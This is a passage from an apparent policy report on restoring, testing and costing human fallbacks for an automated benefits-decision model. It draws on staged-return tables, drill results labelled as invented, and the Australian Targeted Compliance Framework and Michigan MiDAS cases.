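Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a way for robots to regain authority over a longer period. They measure how far a robot has drifted from its certified condition as

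Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

where S(t) is its state at time t, B is the region of behaviour and surroundings in which it was certified, and d is the distance between them. The distance is zero inside the region. A confirmed drift beyond the permitted margin automatically reduces the robot's authority, but only a human review can expand it. If the surroundings have changed while the robot has not, they call for a new certification instead, because the old one no longer describes the place where the robot works.

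A suspended robot would first work with a person confirming every consequential output. It would then go through a supervised trial and an audit of the cause and the repair. If its authorisation had been revoked, it would also need full recertification. Any confirmed failure that led to a recertification would become a compulsory test. Eide and Holt argue that the process for restoring a robot has to be as clear as the process for suspending it, because operators who expect every suspension to be permanent will try to avoid detection.

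The pathway is only a proposal, and Eide and Holt call the lack of empirical validation their framework's most important gap. They work for Wybe Labs, a company that develops governance tools. Their case for restricting authority quickly and restoring it slowly assumes that a restriction does little lasting harm. That may be true of restricting a warehouse robot, but suspending a benefits system leaves people without money.

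### A staged return

The benefits agency could return authority to its model in four stages, with the conditions for each fixed before any suspension.

| Stage | What the system does | Evidence needed to move on | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Processes the claims caseworkers decide, but nobody uses its output | No more than 28 errors in 960 claims, and no sign of the old fault | More errors, or the old fault: return to repair |
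| Approval | Drafts decisions, which caseworkers approve or change | Caseworkers change few drafts and catch nearly all planted errors | Frequent changes: return to comparison. Missed planted errors: slow down |
| Limited share | Decides 600 randomly chosen claims a day | Fewer than six errors in each daily audit of 100 | Six or more, confirmed by a second sample: return to approval |
| Full operation | Decides all claims | Daily audits continue | The usual trigger: suspend |

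The comparison stage lasts two days if caseworkers decide 480 claims a day. At its normal 2% error rate, the model would make about 19 errors in 960 claims and pass about 98% of the time. A model with a 5% error rate would make about 48 errors and almost never pass. When the model and a caseworker disagree, the agency needs a second caseworker to settle the disagreement, since the first may be wrong. Three-quarters of the claims in this comparison are urgent, because caseworkers take those first, so the test is much weaker for ordinary claims.

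In the approval stage, people are formally in charge, but they may not have enough time to exercise judgement. A caseworker who decides 24 claims in an eight-hour day spends 20 minutes on each. If checking a draft takes ten minutes, the reserve can approve 960 claims a day. To approve all 2,400, caseworkers could spend only four minutes on each. The planted errors show whether they are still reading the claims. Eide and Holt call the approval stage "shadow mode", but engineers often use that name for the comparison stage, so a contract that uses the term should define it.

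Limiting the system's share of claims also limits the damage if the repair has failed. At a 10% error rate, 600 decisions a day would include 48 more wrong ones than usual. The agency would then reach its error tolerance of 240 in five days, compared with a day and a quarter at full volume.

A model that a supplier withdraws and later restores should also start at the comparison stage, because it may have changed. Fable 5, for example, came back with a new classifier.

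### Undoing a command and undoing its consequence

An action is reversible if staff can put everyone affected back where they were. It is compensable if they can't do that but money or another remedy can make up for the loss. It is irreversible if it causes a loss that no remedy can fully repair.

| What the system did | What staff can undo | What may remain | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a claim, with the letter still at the printer | Remove the letter and reopen the claim | A short delay | Reversible |
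| Refused a claimant, who then borrowed to pay rent | Approve the claim and pay the arrears | Interest and charges | Compensable |
| Paid someone who was not entitled, who then spent the money | Ask for repayment | A debt, or a loss for the agency | Compensable |
| Told the housing office about a wrong refusal, after which the claimant lost her home | Correct both records | Eviction | Irreversible |
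| Sent a claimant's address to a violent former partner | Ask the recipient to delete it | The partner knows the address | Irreversible |

An agency can change "refused" to "approved" in its database in a second, but the later it does so, the less harm it prevents. A correction on the afternoon of the refusal prevents nearly all the harm. A month later, the claimant may have missed a rent payment and given up on the claim. Another organisation may also have acted on the refusal, so the agency has to tell everyone who received the original decision that it was wrong.

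*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents. Restoring files from a snapshot does not recall a message the agent has already sent, and if an agent buys a non-refundable ticket by mistake, its owner may only be able to seek compensation. Of the 63 public papers and documents about such agents that the paper examined, 37 clearly described monitoring or records of what an agent did, two clearly described a way to repair its effects, and one clearly described a way for people to challenge its actions. One researcher did most of the classification, and the systems may have undisclosed safeguards, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such safeguards are. They do suggest that a buyer who asks only whether an agent keeps logs will miss the harder question of what happens after a mistake.

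### Finding the wrong decisions

The benefits agency's model had issued about 12,000 decisions at a 10% error rate by the time the agency suspended it, so about 1,200 were wrong. The fault caused about 960 of these errors, and the other 240 reflect the model's usual 2% error rate. If reviewing a decision takes as long as making one, the 20 caseworkers need 25 working days to check all 12,000. During the suspension, only the five who are not deciding urgent claims are free to do this, and they would need 100 working days.

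Logs can shorten this considerably. Suppose the fault causes only wrongful refusals and mainly affects people with more than one former employer, who make a fifth of all claims. The table assumes that the usual errors are spread evenly and that reviewers catch every error in the decisions they check.

| Decisions reviewed | Number | Working days for all 20 caseworkers | Wrong decisions found | Wrong decisions missed |
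|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12,000 | 25 | 1,200 | None |
| Refusals | 4,560 | 9.5 | About 1,030 | About 170 |
| Refusals of people with several former employers | 1,680 | 3.5 | About 975 | About 225 |

The narrowest review finds about four-fifths of the wrong decisions in a seventh of the time. It misses wrongful approvals, which harm the agency more than the claimant, and some ordinary mistakes that people could still appeal. About 250 of the 1,680 refusals are urgent. Five caseworkers can review those in just over two days, so they should begin while the engineers are still working on the model.

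The repaired model can also help with the search by reprocessing all 12,000 claims in two days without issuing any decisions. Caseworkers can then review only the claims on which the old and repaired models disagree. The models will disagree on the 960 faulty refusals if the repaired model repeats all the old model's usual errors, and on up to 1,440 claims if it makes an equal number of different errors. In either case, the review will take the full reserve two or three days. It won't catch errors that both models make.

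These shortcuts all depend on having found the right cause, so the agency should also sample the 2,880 refusals it has not reviewed. Suppose a second fault wrongly refused 20 of those people. A random sample of 300 would include about two of them on average, with about an 11% chance of including none. Even if two turned up, they would be hard to notice among the six or so errors the agency would normally expect in 300 decisions.

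Sampling by risk works better against this kind of fault. If the 20 people belong to a group of 100 refused claimants who are paid in cash, a sample of 50 from that group would contain about ten errors, where caseworkers expected one. If the agency sampled 50 refusals from each of 12 such groups, it would review 600 in a day and a quarter. But caseworkers can only sample groups that the logs record. If the logs don't show how claimants were paid, the errors stay spread among all the refusals.

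Logs can mislead reviewers in other ways. If the model misread a payslip and logged the wrong income, the refusal will look correct to anyone who checks the log without opening the payslip. A log of decisions also omits people who gave up before the system decided their case. The agency may also have the wrong start date for the fault. Each additional day of faulty decisions adds 2,400 cases, and checking them all would take the whole reserve five days.

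### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

An Australian case shows how much longer this work can take in practice. The Targeted Compliance Framework began in 2018, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The framework lets the government suspend, reduce or cancel the benefits of job seekers who persistently fail to complete required activities. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs it with another agency, Services Australia.

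A law passed in 2022 required a person to consider a job seeker's circumstances before deciding whether to cut payments. The computer system kept applying the old approach and automatically ended payments to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to the news agency AAP. The technology magazine Information Age reports that the system cancelled benefits as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and quotes the Ombudsman's finding that "the decision-makers themselves did not embark upon that discretionary consideration".

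The Commonwealth Ombudsman also reports 45 automated cancellations under another section of the law, which the government stopped using on 24 September 2024. The two groups add up to the 1,009 people in Information Age's headline. James (2025), then the department's secretary, announced further pauses in March 2025. According to Austaxpolicy's summary, the Ombudsman found that the cancellations under the main section were unlawful. DEWR accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations in its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

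The fault arose because the software was not updated when the law changed. Rolling back to a stable version would not have helped, because every earlier version was written for the old law. An agency therefore has to check a saved version against current rules as well as its past performance.

Putting things right for the people affected has been slow. Many had to produce detailed old documents to get their money back, according to Shepparton News. The department now uses its own data to identify people who are probably owed compensation and, from October 2026, invites them in batches to claim it. DEWR says that people without an invitation can also apply, including for non-financial loss. This is less work for claimants than if the department waited for complaints, but they still have to make a claim, more than two years after the department discovered the error. Compensation also involves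 working out what would have happened without the error. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* lists questions such as whether the person had found a job or was receiving a different payment.

The department is restoring the framework in stages. On 26 October 2026, it resumed cancelling payments to people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspending payments to people who refuse work. It expects to resume the remaining parts in early 2027. Duggan, the department's secretary, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that each part would return only once the secretary was satisfied that the processes and IT systems would work lawfully. The head of the organisation that ran the faulty system therefore also approves its return.

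Advocates object that the government has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decision-making (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the now-resumed rules in a single year before the pause. At that rate, an error in 1.3% of cancellations would affect over 1,000 people a year, about as many as the original failures affected in total. The department may well have good evidence that its repairs work, but the advocates are right that people outside the department need to see it.

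### Restarting while the backlog grows

The Australian government could pause one kind of cancellation for 25 months because job seekers kept their payments during the pause. The benefits agency cannot suspend its model for that long, because with the model off and urgent claims going first, ordinary claims reach their ten-day limit after 10.6 days. A staged return uses up part of that time.

Suppose the agency spends two days each on comparison, approval and a limited share. It decides 120 ordinary claims a day during the repair and comparison, 600 a day during approval, and 620 a day while the system has a limited share and caseworkers carry out audits. If the repair takes x days and 2,040 ordinary claims arrive daily, the oldest will have waited

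x + 6 − (120(x + 2) + 2 × 600 + 2 × 620)/2,040

days when full operation begins. Setting this equal to ten gives an x of about 5.6 days. The staged return has therefore cut the time available for the repair almost in half.

When the suspension ends, about 20,400 claims are waiting. The pressure that made the manager reluctant to suspend the system now tempts her to treat a doubtful audit as a pass. Someone who isn't responsible for output should therefore approve the restart, using criteria written before the queue formed.

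The case for a quick restart is still serious. After 5.6 days of suspension, about 10,800 claims are waiting, and a two-day comparison delays them all by that long. Suppose one repair in ten fails, and a failed repair would run for two days at 6,000 decisions a day before anyone stopped it. Comparison then prevents an average of 96 wrong decisions, so it is worth the delay only if one wrong decision does more harm than delaying about 110 claims by two days. If half of all repairs fail, that number drops to about 23. The agency should insist on the full comparison when engineers are unsure of the cause, and be willing to shorten it when they can reproduce the fault and show that it is gone.

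The agency can shorten the comparison without losing the evidence by running the repaired model on the 5,000 audited claims it saved for testing substitutes. The model can process them in less than a day while caseworkers continue to handle new claims. The agency should add the wrongful refusals it has already found, because a test set collected before the fault may contain few claims like them.

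The agency can also control how fast the restored system works. At 6,000 decisions a day, the system would clear the backlog in just under six days, but if the fault returned, it would use up the error tolerance in half a day. At 3,600 a day, clearing the backlog would take 17 days, and the tolerance would last about 20 hours if the system ran around the clock. The extra eight hours are too few for a daily audit to catch the fault in time, and claimants would face delays for 11 more days. Holding refusals until an audit has passed protects claimants better than slowing all decisions.

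The agency can restore approvals first if it has established that the fault affects only refusals. That would clear most of the queue within the first week, leaving the agency time to test the refusals properly.

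## Testing whether the arrangements work

Suppose the benefits agency's managers tell its board that they can suspend the model before it exceeds its error tolerance, and keep urgent claims within their one-day limit while it is off. The board has to decide whether to believe them, and written plans and annual reviews are weak evidence. Knight Capital reviewed its controls every year without discovering that it had no reliable way to stop its router.

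### Four kinds of test

Organisations use the word "test" for activities that provide very different evidence.

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Someone reads the plans, contracts and contact lists | Missing steps, unnamed people, conflicting deadlines | Whether any of it works |
| Discussion exercise | Staff talk through a scenario around a table | Whether people agree on who decides what | How long each step takes |
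| Technical stop in a test environment | Engineers stop a copy of the system | Whether the switch works and an older version starts | Whether staff can take over, or whether the real system has connections the copy lacks |
| Live suspension of part of the service | The system loses its authority over some real cases, or over all of them for a few hours | Whether people, software and suppliers work together at real volume | How they would cope with a longer or different disruption |

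The agency should start with the cheaper tests, which can catch simple errors, such as a wrong telephone number, without a live suspension. But each test can miss problems that the next one reveals. For example, a supervisor might say in a discussion exercise that she would ring the printer room to hold back refusals, and discover only in a live suspension that nobody there answers the phone after 3pm.

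American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that US banking regulators encourage discussion exercises, while the UK's largest institutions must withstand simulated attacks on their working systems. The 2025 UK tests still found basic weaknesses, including in how institutions controlled identities and access. A bank could overlook such a weakness in a discussion, where participants assume the right people can log in.

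A stop button needs the same scrutiny. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that banks need a "rehearsed, governed playbook" covering authority, triggers, fallbacks and notification. The article's title, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, comes from a survey figure. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how many of the other 28% have tested their switches.

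### What regulators have found

The FCA's 2026 review of UK financial firms gives some idea of how organisations test their claims when a regulator requires them to. According to HFW, the FCA praised firms that tested scenarios bad enough to breach their impact tolerances and then planned longer-term improvements. A firm needs tests this severe to find its limits. HFW reports that the FCA also praised test plans that recorded assumptions, recovery times, workarounds and the reasons for choosing each scenario.

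The FCA expects firms to correct the untested claims of full recovery mentioned earlier. Covington adds that some firms had not tested their communication plans, while better-prepared firms had planned for losing their usual channels. The benefits agency would be unprepared for such a loss if it planned to announce delays on a website that runs on the same servers as its model.

The FCA also named the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as severe but plausible scenarios that firms should consider. Google Cloud had an outage in October 2026. *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026) lists Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut among the banks whose customers reported problems.

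Banks seem more confident than their testing justifies when it comes to AI as well. According to KPMG (2026), over 90% of banking executives believe they could cope with a major AI disruption. About half have run only one scenario test for such a disruption, and over a quarter have run none. If the same executives answered both questions, more than 15% are confident without having run a test. KPMG sells advice on such preparations, so it has an interest in finding a gap.

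UK authorities have been slower to test for AI failures than Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted. The committee called for AI stress tests on 20 January 2026 (Gerace, 2026, *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*). Breeden (2026) replied on 1 April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the Bank of England was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. A taskforce of authorities and firms had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. These scenarios help a bank prepare for an attack, but they don't test whether it could manage without its own credit model. In October, the Bank was still considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, 2026, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*).

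The Bank of England is already running a more general test of supplier failure. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes CORST26, a voluntary exercise launched in April 2026 in which a cloud company and other suppliers suffer a disruption. The Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. Participants in the 2024 edition modelled hypothetical disruptions, supplied data and attended workshops, so it was closer to a discussion exercise than to a live suspension.

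The 2022 edition tested a loss of data integrity in a retail payment scheme. It found that firms should prepare both to make payments another way and to reduce the harm from a disruption, for example by giving customers credit. The benefits agency could similarly reduce harm by paying an advance to claimants in urgent need.

Other exercises have produced little public evidence. HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) reports that the G7 countries "successfully concluded" a simulation of a large cyberattack on 18 May. The announcement gives no response times and mentions no failures, so outsiders cannot judge how well the authorities did.

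### A full drill at the benefits agency

A drill needs a scenario severe enough that the agency might breach its tolerances and plausible enough that nobody can dismiss the result. In this scenario, a large employer closes and claims rise by half, to 3,600 a day. Ten of the 20 caseworkers are ill. The model starts wrongly refusing claims from people with redundancy payments. The agency suspends it and asks the supplier for help, but the supplier is unavailable.

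If the ten caseworkers had to decide every claim, urgent claims would start to miss their one-day limit after 1.8 days. The fixed rule that approves half of all claims would leave the caseworkers 270 urgent claims a day. They can decide 240, so urgent claims would start to miss the limit after nine days. If the rule approved only 40% of claims, this would happen in less than four days. The drill therefore has to test the rule as well as the caseworkers.

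Staff know that the agency holds unannounced drills, but only a planner and an observer know the date of each one. The observer can end a drill at any time and must do so if real urgent claims are about to miss their limit.

On Monday, the planner replaces ten of the 100 decisions in the daily audit sample with wrong ones to imitate a fault that raises the error rate to about 10%. The wrong decisions exist only in the sample, so no claimant receives them. On Tuesday, the caseworkers who check the sample should raise the alarm. When the supervisor orders a stop, the model actually stops deciding claims for four hours.

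The planner then picks ten caseworkers at random and sends them away from their desks, because managers would probably choose the people they could most easily spare. An engineer blocks the connection to the supplier's computers, which also reveals any other program that nobody knew depended on them. To imitate the surge, the planner adds old claims with known answers to the queue, marked so that the agency's software won't issue letters or payments for them.

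The table gives invented results, measured in working hours from 9am to 5pm.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | First faulty decision, 9am Monday | Audit alarm, 10am Tuesday | 9 hours |
| Decide | Audit alarm | Supervisor orders a stop, 10:50am | 50 minutes |
| Stop | Supervisor's order | No automated decision can leave the agency, 11:15am | 25 minutes |
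| Reach manual output | Model has stopped | Ten caseworkers start deciding 30 claims an hour, 12:45pm | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Return | Order to begin restoration, 3:15pm Tuesday | Model decides all claims again, 1pm Wednesday | 5 hours 45 minutes |

The agency took 10 hours and 15 minutes to detect the fault and stop the model. At a 10% error rate, the model makes 24 additional wrong decisions an hour, so a real fault would have caused 246, just above the error tolerance of 240. The supervisor spent 40 minutes looking for a senior manager to confirm her decision, although she already had the authority to make it. If she had acted at once, the agency would have stayed within its tolerance.

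The slow start to manual work did more damage. If s is the time lost at the start, in days, the limit for urgent claims in this scenario is

T = 9 − 8s

Each hour lost (an eighth of a working day) therefore shortens the limit by a day. The caseworkers took an hour and a half to find the list of claims and log in, so the agency could have kept urgent claims on time for 7.5 days instead of nine. A discussion exercise would probably have missed this, because an hour and a half of confusion on the first morning sounds harmless.

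The drill gives much weaker evidence about the quality of manual decisions. In the remaining two and a half hours, the caseworkers decide 75 claims, about 25 of which have known answers. Caseworkers with an error rate of 8% would make at most one mistake in those 25 about 40% of the time. Colleagues should therefore decide all 75 again without seeing the first answers, and the agency should combine the results of several drills.

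Restoration follows the four stages described in the previous section, shortened because the model has no real fault. Engineers compare its answers with the caseworkers' on Tuesday afternoon, caseworkers approve its drafts early on Wednesday, and the model then decides a limited share of claims until 1pm. This tests the handovers between stages, but not whether anyone would resist the pressure to skip a stage after ten days of suspension, with more than 20,000 claims waiting.

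### When the person in charge changes or is absent

The drill above depended on a supervisor who knew the system. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, propose testing what happens without such a person. They consider software organisations where AI agents do much of the work and one person or body has final authority to accept the remaining risk. They distinguish "takeoverability", how well a new person can assume that responsibility, from "anchor-absence resilience", how safely the system can run or wait while the usual person is temporarily away.

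One proposed test of takeoverability is to choose a qualified person who has not worked on the system day to day. That person must identify the current approved version, stop the agents, install a fix, restore the service, explain how the system is built and accept responsibility for it. Testers would record whether the takeover succeeded, how long it took, how long the person needed to get the right permissions and which dependencies nobody had documented. For a temporary absence, they would check whether the system reduces its own activity, blocks high-risk changes, continues low-risk tasks approved in advance and waits safely.

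Wang and Liu propose these tests but report no results. They predict that organisations with higher takeoverability will transfer responsibility faster. Because they also propose takeover time as a measure of continuity, the prediction could be true by definition unless researchers measure takeoverability separately.

The tests are still useful to the benefits agency. In its next drill, the planner could send the supervisor home and ask the head of audit to take over. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses responsibility for AI programming tools, treats authority, access, tools and time as separate requirements for halting a system. The head of audit might have written authority to stop the model but lack the account permissions, or she might have both but be in a meeting until noon.

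The planner could also leave the post empty for an afternoon. Refusals should then stay on hold, the fixed rule should keep approving claims, and nobody should be able to restart the model. Leaving the post empty is safe only for a limited time, because people are waiting for money. In the combined scenario, someone else would have to take over well before the 7.5 days ran out.

### Whether live tests harm users

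A live test may harm the people it is supposed to protect. In the agency's drill, about 700 ordinary claims wait overnight on Tuesday, and the model clears them by Wednesday evening. Some of those claimants will miss a day's income they needed. Four such drills a year would delay about 2,800 of the agency's 600,000 annual claims, fewer than one in 200, by roughly a day.

To reduce the remaining harm from a drill, caseworkers decide urgent claims first, a second caseworker checks manual refusals before they go out, and the observer can restore the model within minutes. None of these protections would exist in an unplanned suspension. A drill that finds the hour and a half lost at the start lets the agency fix the delay before it affects hundreds of urgent claimants.

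This reasoning doesn't justify every live test. The payment company shouldn't switch off its fraud filter for a morning, but it could send 1% of small payments through its fixed rules and compare the outcomes. A hospital could take one ward off a program that warns of deteriorating patients and have extra nurses make regular checks there. Some live tests would still be too dangerous. A driverless-car operator shouldn't cut power to a city to see how its cars behave. It has to rely on closed tracks and simulated requests for help, so it should make a weaker claim about its readiness.

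An organisation should be wary of using the danger of a live test as an excuse not to run one. If it can't stop the system for an hour on a quiet day with everyone prepared, it probably can't do so safely during a real failure. The board should treat that inability as evidence against the managers' claim that the arrangements work.

### How little a few successes prove

Suppose the agency completes 12 drills without a failure. If each drill has the same independent probability p of failing, the chance that all n drills succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

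p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 12 drills without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 22%. Arrangements that fail 22% of the time would still pass 12 drills in a row about 5% of the time. After four drills without a failure, the bound is 53%. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 consecutive passes, or nearly 15 years of quarterly drills. The agency would have replaced its model several times by then, so the early drills would provide little evidence about the current one.

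Real drills provide even less evidence than this, because they are rarely independent. Suppose only one engineer can restore the caseworkers' access to the database, and she doesn't work on Fridays. Every suspension that begins on a Friday, one working day in five, would fail. If the agency always holds its drills on Tuesdays, it will never discover this, however many it completes. The same problem arises when one experienced supervisor is always on duty or the planner reuses a familiar scenario.

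Drills are also easier than the events they imitate. Participants know that the observer will end the exercise by the afternoon. A four-hour stop cannot show how tired ten caseworkers would be after a week, and the supplier's other customers aren't all looking for a replacement on the same day, as they might be in a real failure. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports that the Bank of England is concerned that frontier AI could shorten the time available to deal with security vulnerabilities. A response that was fast enough in last year's drill may therefore be too slow in the next attack.

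Tests of individual components can supply some of the missing evidence because they are easy enough to repeat. The agency can check every caseworker's login each morning, stop a copy of the model every night and telephone the duty supervisor at random times. If a suspension depends on five components and each fails no more than 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is no more than 5%, even if their failures are related. But showing with 95% confidence that a component fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 independent tests without a failure. Software tests can reach that number in a few months, but a supervisor who received 299 test calls would stop treating them as real.

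Component tests also miss failures between components. The stop switch may work and every caseworker may be able to log in, but the caseworkers may no longer know which claims are urgent because the model had been labelling them. The agency therefore needs frequent component tests and occasional full drills, and it should vary the day, people and scenario of each drill. It should repeat the relevant tests whenever the model, the supplier or key staff change.

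### Evidence to demand

The board should ask for the original records rather than a summary written by the managers whose claim it is judging. Some of the warning signs below have innocent explanations, but the managers should have to give them.

| Evidence to demand | Sign that the test was staged |
|---|---|
| Time-stamped logs for each step, from detection to return | A report that the test "succeeded", without times |
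| A list of who knew the date in advance | Extra staff on duty or cancelled leave |
| The number and difficulty of the cases sent to the fallback | Few cases, or only simple ones |
| Manual decisions checked against known answers | Figures for speed but not for accuracy |
| At least one scenario that breached a tolerance, with dated repairs and a repeat test | No failures in any test |
| A takeover by someone outside the usual team | The same expert present every time |
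| A record of changes to the model, supplier and staff since the last drill | A test of a version no longer in use |

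## What the safeguards cost early adopters

The benefits agency pays its 20 reserve caseworkers every year, including years when nothing goes wrong. If it adopts AI early, it has to decide how many to keep before anyone knows how often such systems fail.

### Separating the costs

In an invented example, a caseworker costs £50,000 a year and the AI system costs £1 million a year. Deciding 2,400 claims a day by hand takes 100 caseworkers, who cost £5 million a year. Replacing all of them with the system saves a net £4 million a year. Keeping 20 as a reserve cuts that saving by a quarter, to £3 million.

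The table separates the reserve from the other costs.

| Cost | In the example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve staff | £1 million a year | The agency |
| Duplicate systems | £50,000 a year to send 5% of claims to a second supplier at the same price per claim, plus a fee for reserved capacity | The agency |
| Audits of 100 decisions a day | About £208,000 a year in caseworkers' time | The agency, within the reserve's salaries |
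| Drills | £16,000 a year in caseworkers' time for four manual days | The agency, within the reserve's salaries; some claimants wait |
| Forgone automation | £225,000 a year for caseworkers to decide urgent refusals | The agency, within the reserve's salaries |
| Slower releases | 72 avoidable wrong decisions each time a six-day check delays a version that cuts errors from 2% to 1.5% | Claimants |

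Adding up the rows would count some salaries twice. Audits and urgent refusals already occupy nearly nine of the 20 caseworkers, and the agency would probably want people to do that work even if it had no reserve. Slower releases are easy to miss because they don't appear in any budget.

### Whether the reserve pays for itself

Let p be the chance of a serious suspension in a given year, and H the harm, in pounds, that the reserve would avert during it. The reserve pays for itself if

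p × H > £1 million

If p is 0.2, or one serious suspension every five years on average, H has to exceed £5 million. If the reserve spends half its time on work the agency needs anyway, the net cost is £500,000 and H has to exceed only £2.5 million.

During a ten-day suspension without a reserve, 3,600 urgent claims would wait an average of five days each. The reserve would prevent nearly all of those 18,000 days of waiting. It is therefore worth its cost if each day of waiting does about £280 of harm to a person who has no money for food, or £140 if half the reserve's time is useful even when nothing is suspended. In a three-day suspension, urgent claimants would wait only 1,620 days in total, so each day would have to do about £3,100 of harm to justify the reserve. The case for the reserve rests mainly on long suspensions, such as those that follow a supplier's withdrawal.

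The calculation leaves out some benefits of a reserve. An agency that has one can stop a doubtful system sooner, which prevents wrong decisions as well as delays, and has people to correct the mistakes afterwards. The calculation also uses averages, so a one-in-500 chance of £500 million in harm counts the same as a one-in-five chance of £5 million, though few boards would treat the two alike. But it assumes that the reserve works, which only drills can show.

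The most serious omission is that the agency pays for the reserve, while claimants bear most of the harm from a suspension. If a tenth of the total harm reaches the agency's own accounts, as legal costs or extra work, its finance director will consider the reserve worthwhile only when that total exceeds £50 million.

### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, an automated system that decided, among other things, whether claimants had committed fraud. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that one of its aims was to save money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff.

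The agency had made cuts of that size a year before the launch. CBS News' *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices* (2012) describes 432 layoffs by 1 October 2012, which left about 800 employees and would save $35 million a year. Officials blamed federal funding cuts, though they also expected technology to streamline the work. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) explains that federal funding for administering benefits falls when unemployment does. Automation was therefore at most part of the reason for the layoffs, but the agency had far fewer staff when it started using MiDAS.

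The number of people suspected of fraud soon rose to five times the old system's average. The state charged penalties of 400% and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. According to Charette, the agency's funds grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year.

A review later found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made by itself were wrong. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review, in which the state checked 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The state then began reviewing about 28,000 others and reversed 47.5% of those it reached in the first months of 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

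People had been involved in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong. The cases may have differed, so the gap between the 85% and 44% error rates doesn't measure how much the people helped. But a 44% error rate shows that their involvement was a poor safeguard. Charette attributes part of the problem to officials' reluctance to question a computer's results, and cites an automated disability rating system for US veterans that overestimated benefits. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings.

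The news site Government Technology reports that the agency stopped letting MiDAS operate without human intervention in August 2015, more than a year after officials should have known about a data problem. The agency kept using MiDAS, with people verifying fraud findings. *Technology and Public Law*, a book chapter on automated government, reports that 1,100 of the people wrongly accused filed for bankruptcy.

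The courts gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Officials had expected the 2012 layoffs to save more than that in seven months. The state also had to refund fines, but if the agency had considered only the settlement, it could have concluded that safeguards weren't worth their price.

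Replacing MiDAS also took a long time. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledged that it could not change its systems quickly and gave this as its reason for the replacement. It had chosen a contractor in November 2022, nine years after MiDAS launched.

### What early adopters still have

An early adopter has little evidence from which to estimate p. Few comparable organisations have run a similar system through a recession or a supplier's collapse. There may be no second supplier that has handled similar claims, and insurers have no record of past losses from which to set a premium. A later adopter can learn from other organisations' failures and buy a product that several of them have already tested.

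An early adopter still has its experienced staff. On the day a benefits agency switches on its model, it employs 100 people who decided claims by hand the day before. They know the rules, their system accounts still work, and the written procedures match their work. To form a reserve, the agency only has to keep 20 of them practiced at deciding claims by hand.

An agency that automates ten years later may have lost the advantage of experienced staff. It might have replaced retiring caseworkers with temporary staff or contracted out parts of the work. If neighbouring agencies dismissed their own caseworkers years ago, there will be few experienced people to hire. The agency may have better software, but it may have to build a reserve of caseworkers from nothing.

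### What it is worth to wait

Economists have a way to value the choice an early adopter still has. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the irreversible development of a wilderness. If people may later learn more about the benefits of preserving the land, leaving it alone for now has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how it relates to a similar idea in business investment.

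Dismissing the last 20 caseworkers is also hard to reverse. Suppose the agency plans to use its system for five years and H is £4 million. There is a one-in-four chance that the system is fragile and p is 0.5. Otherwise the system is sound and p is 0.1. The average p is 0.2, so the expected harm without a reserve is £0.8 million a year. This is less than the reserve costs, so the simple calculation favours dismissal. But suppose the agency would learn from a year's experience whether its system is fragile or sound.

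| Choice | Expected cost in year 1 | Expected cost in years 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the reserve now | £0.8 million | £3.2 million | £4 million |
| Keep the reserve for all five years | £1 million | £4 million | £5 million |
| Keep it for a year, then decide | £1 million | £2.2 million | £3.2 million |

If the system turns out to be fragile, the agency keeps the caseworkers for £4 million and avoids £8 million of expected harm. If it is sound, the agency dismisses them and accepts £1.6 million of expected harm. Waiting costs an extra £0.2 million in the first year and saves an average of £1 million later.

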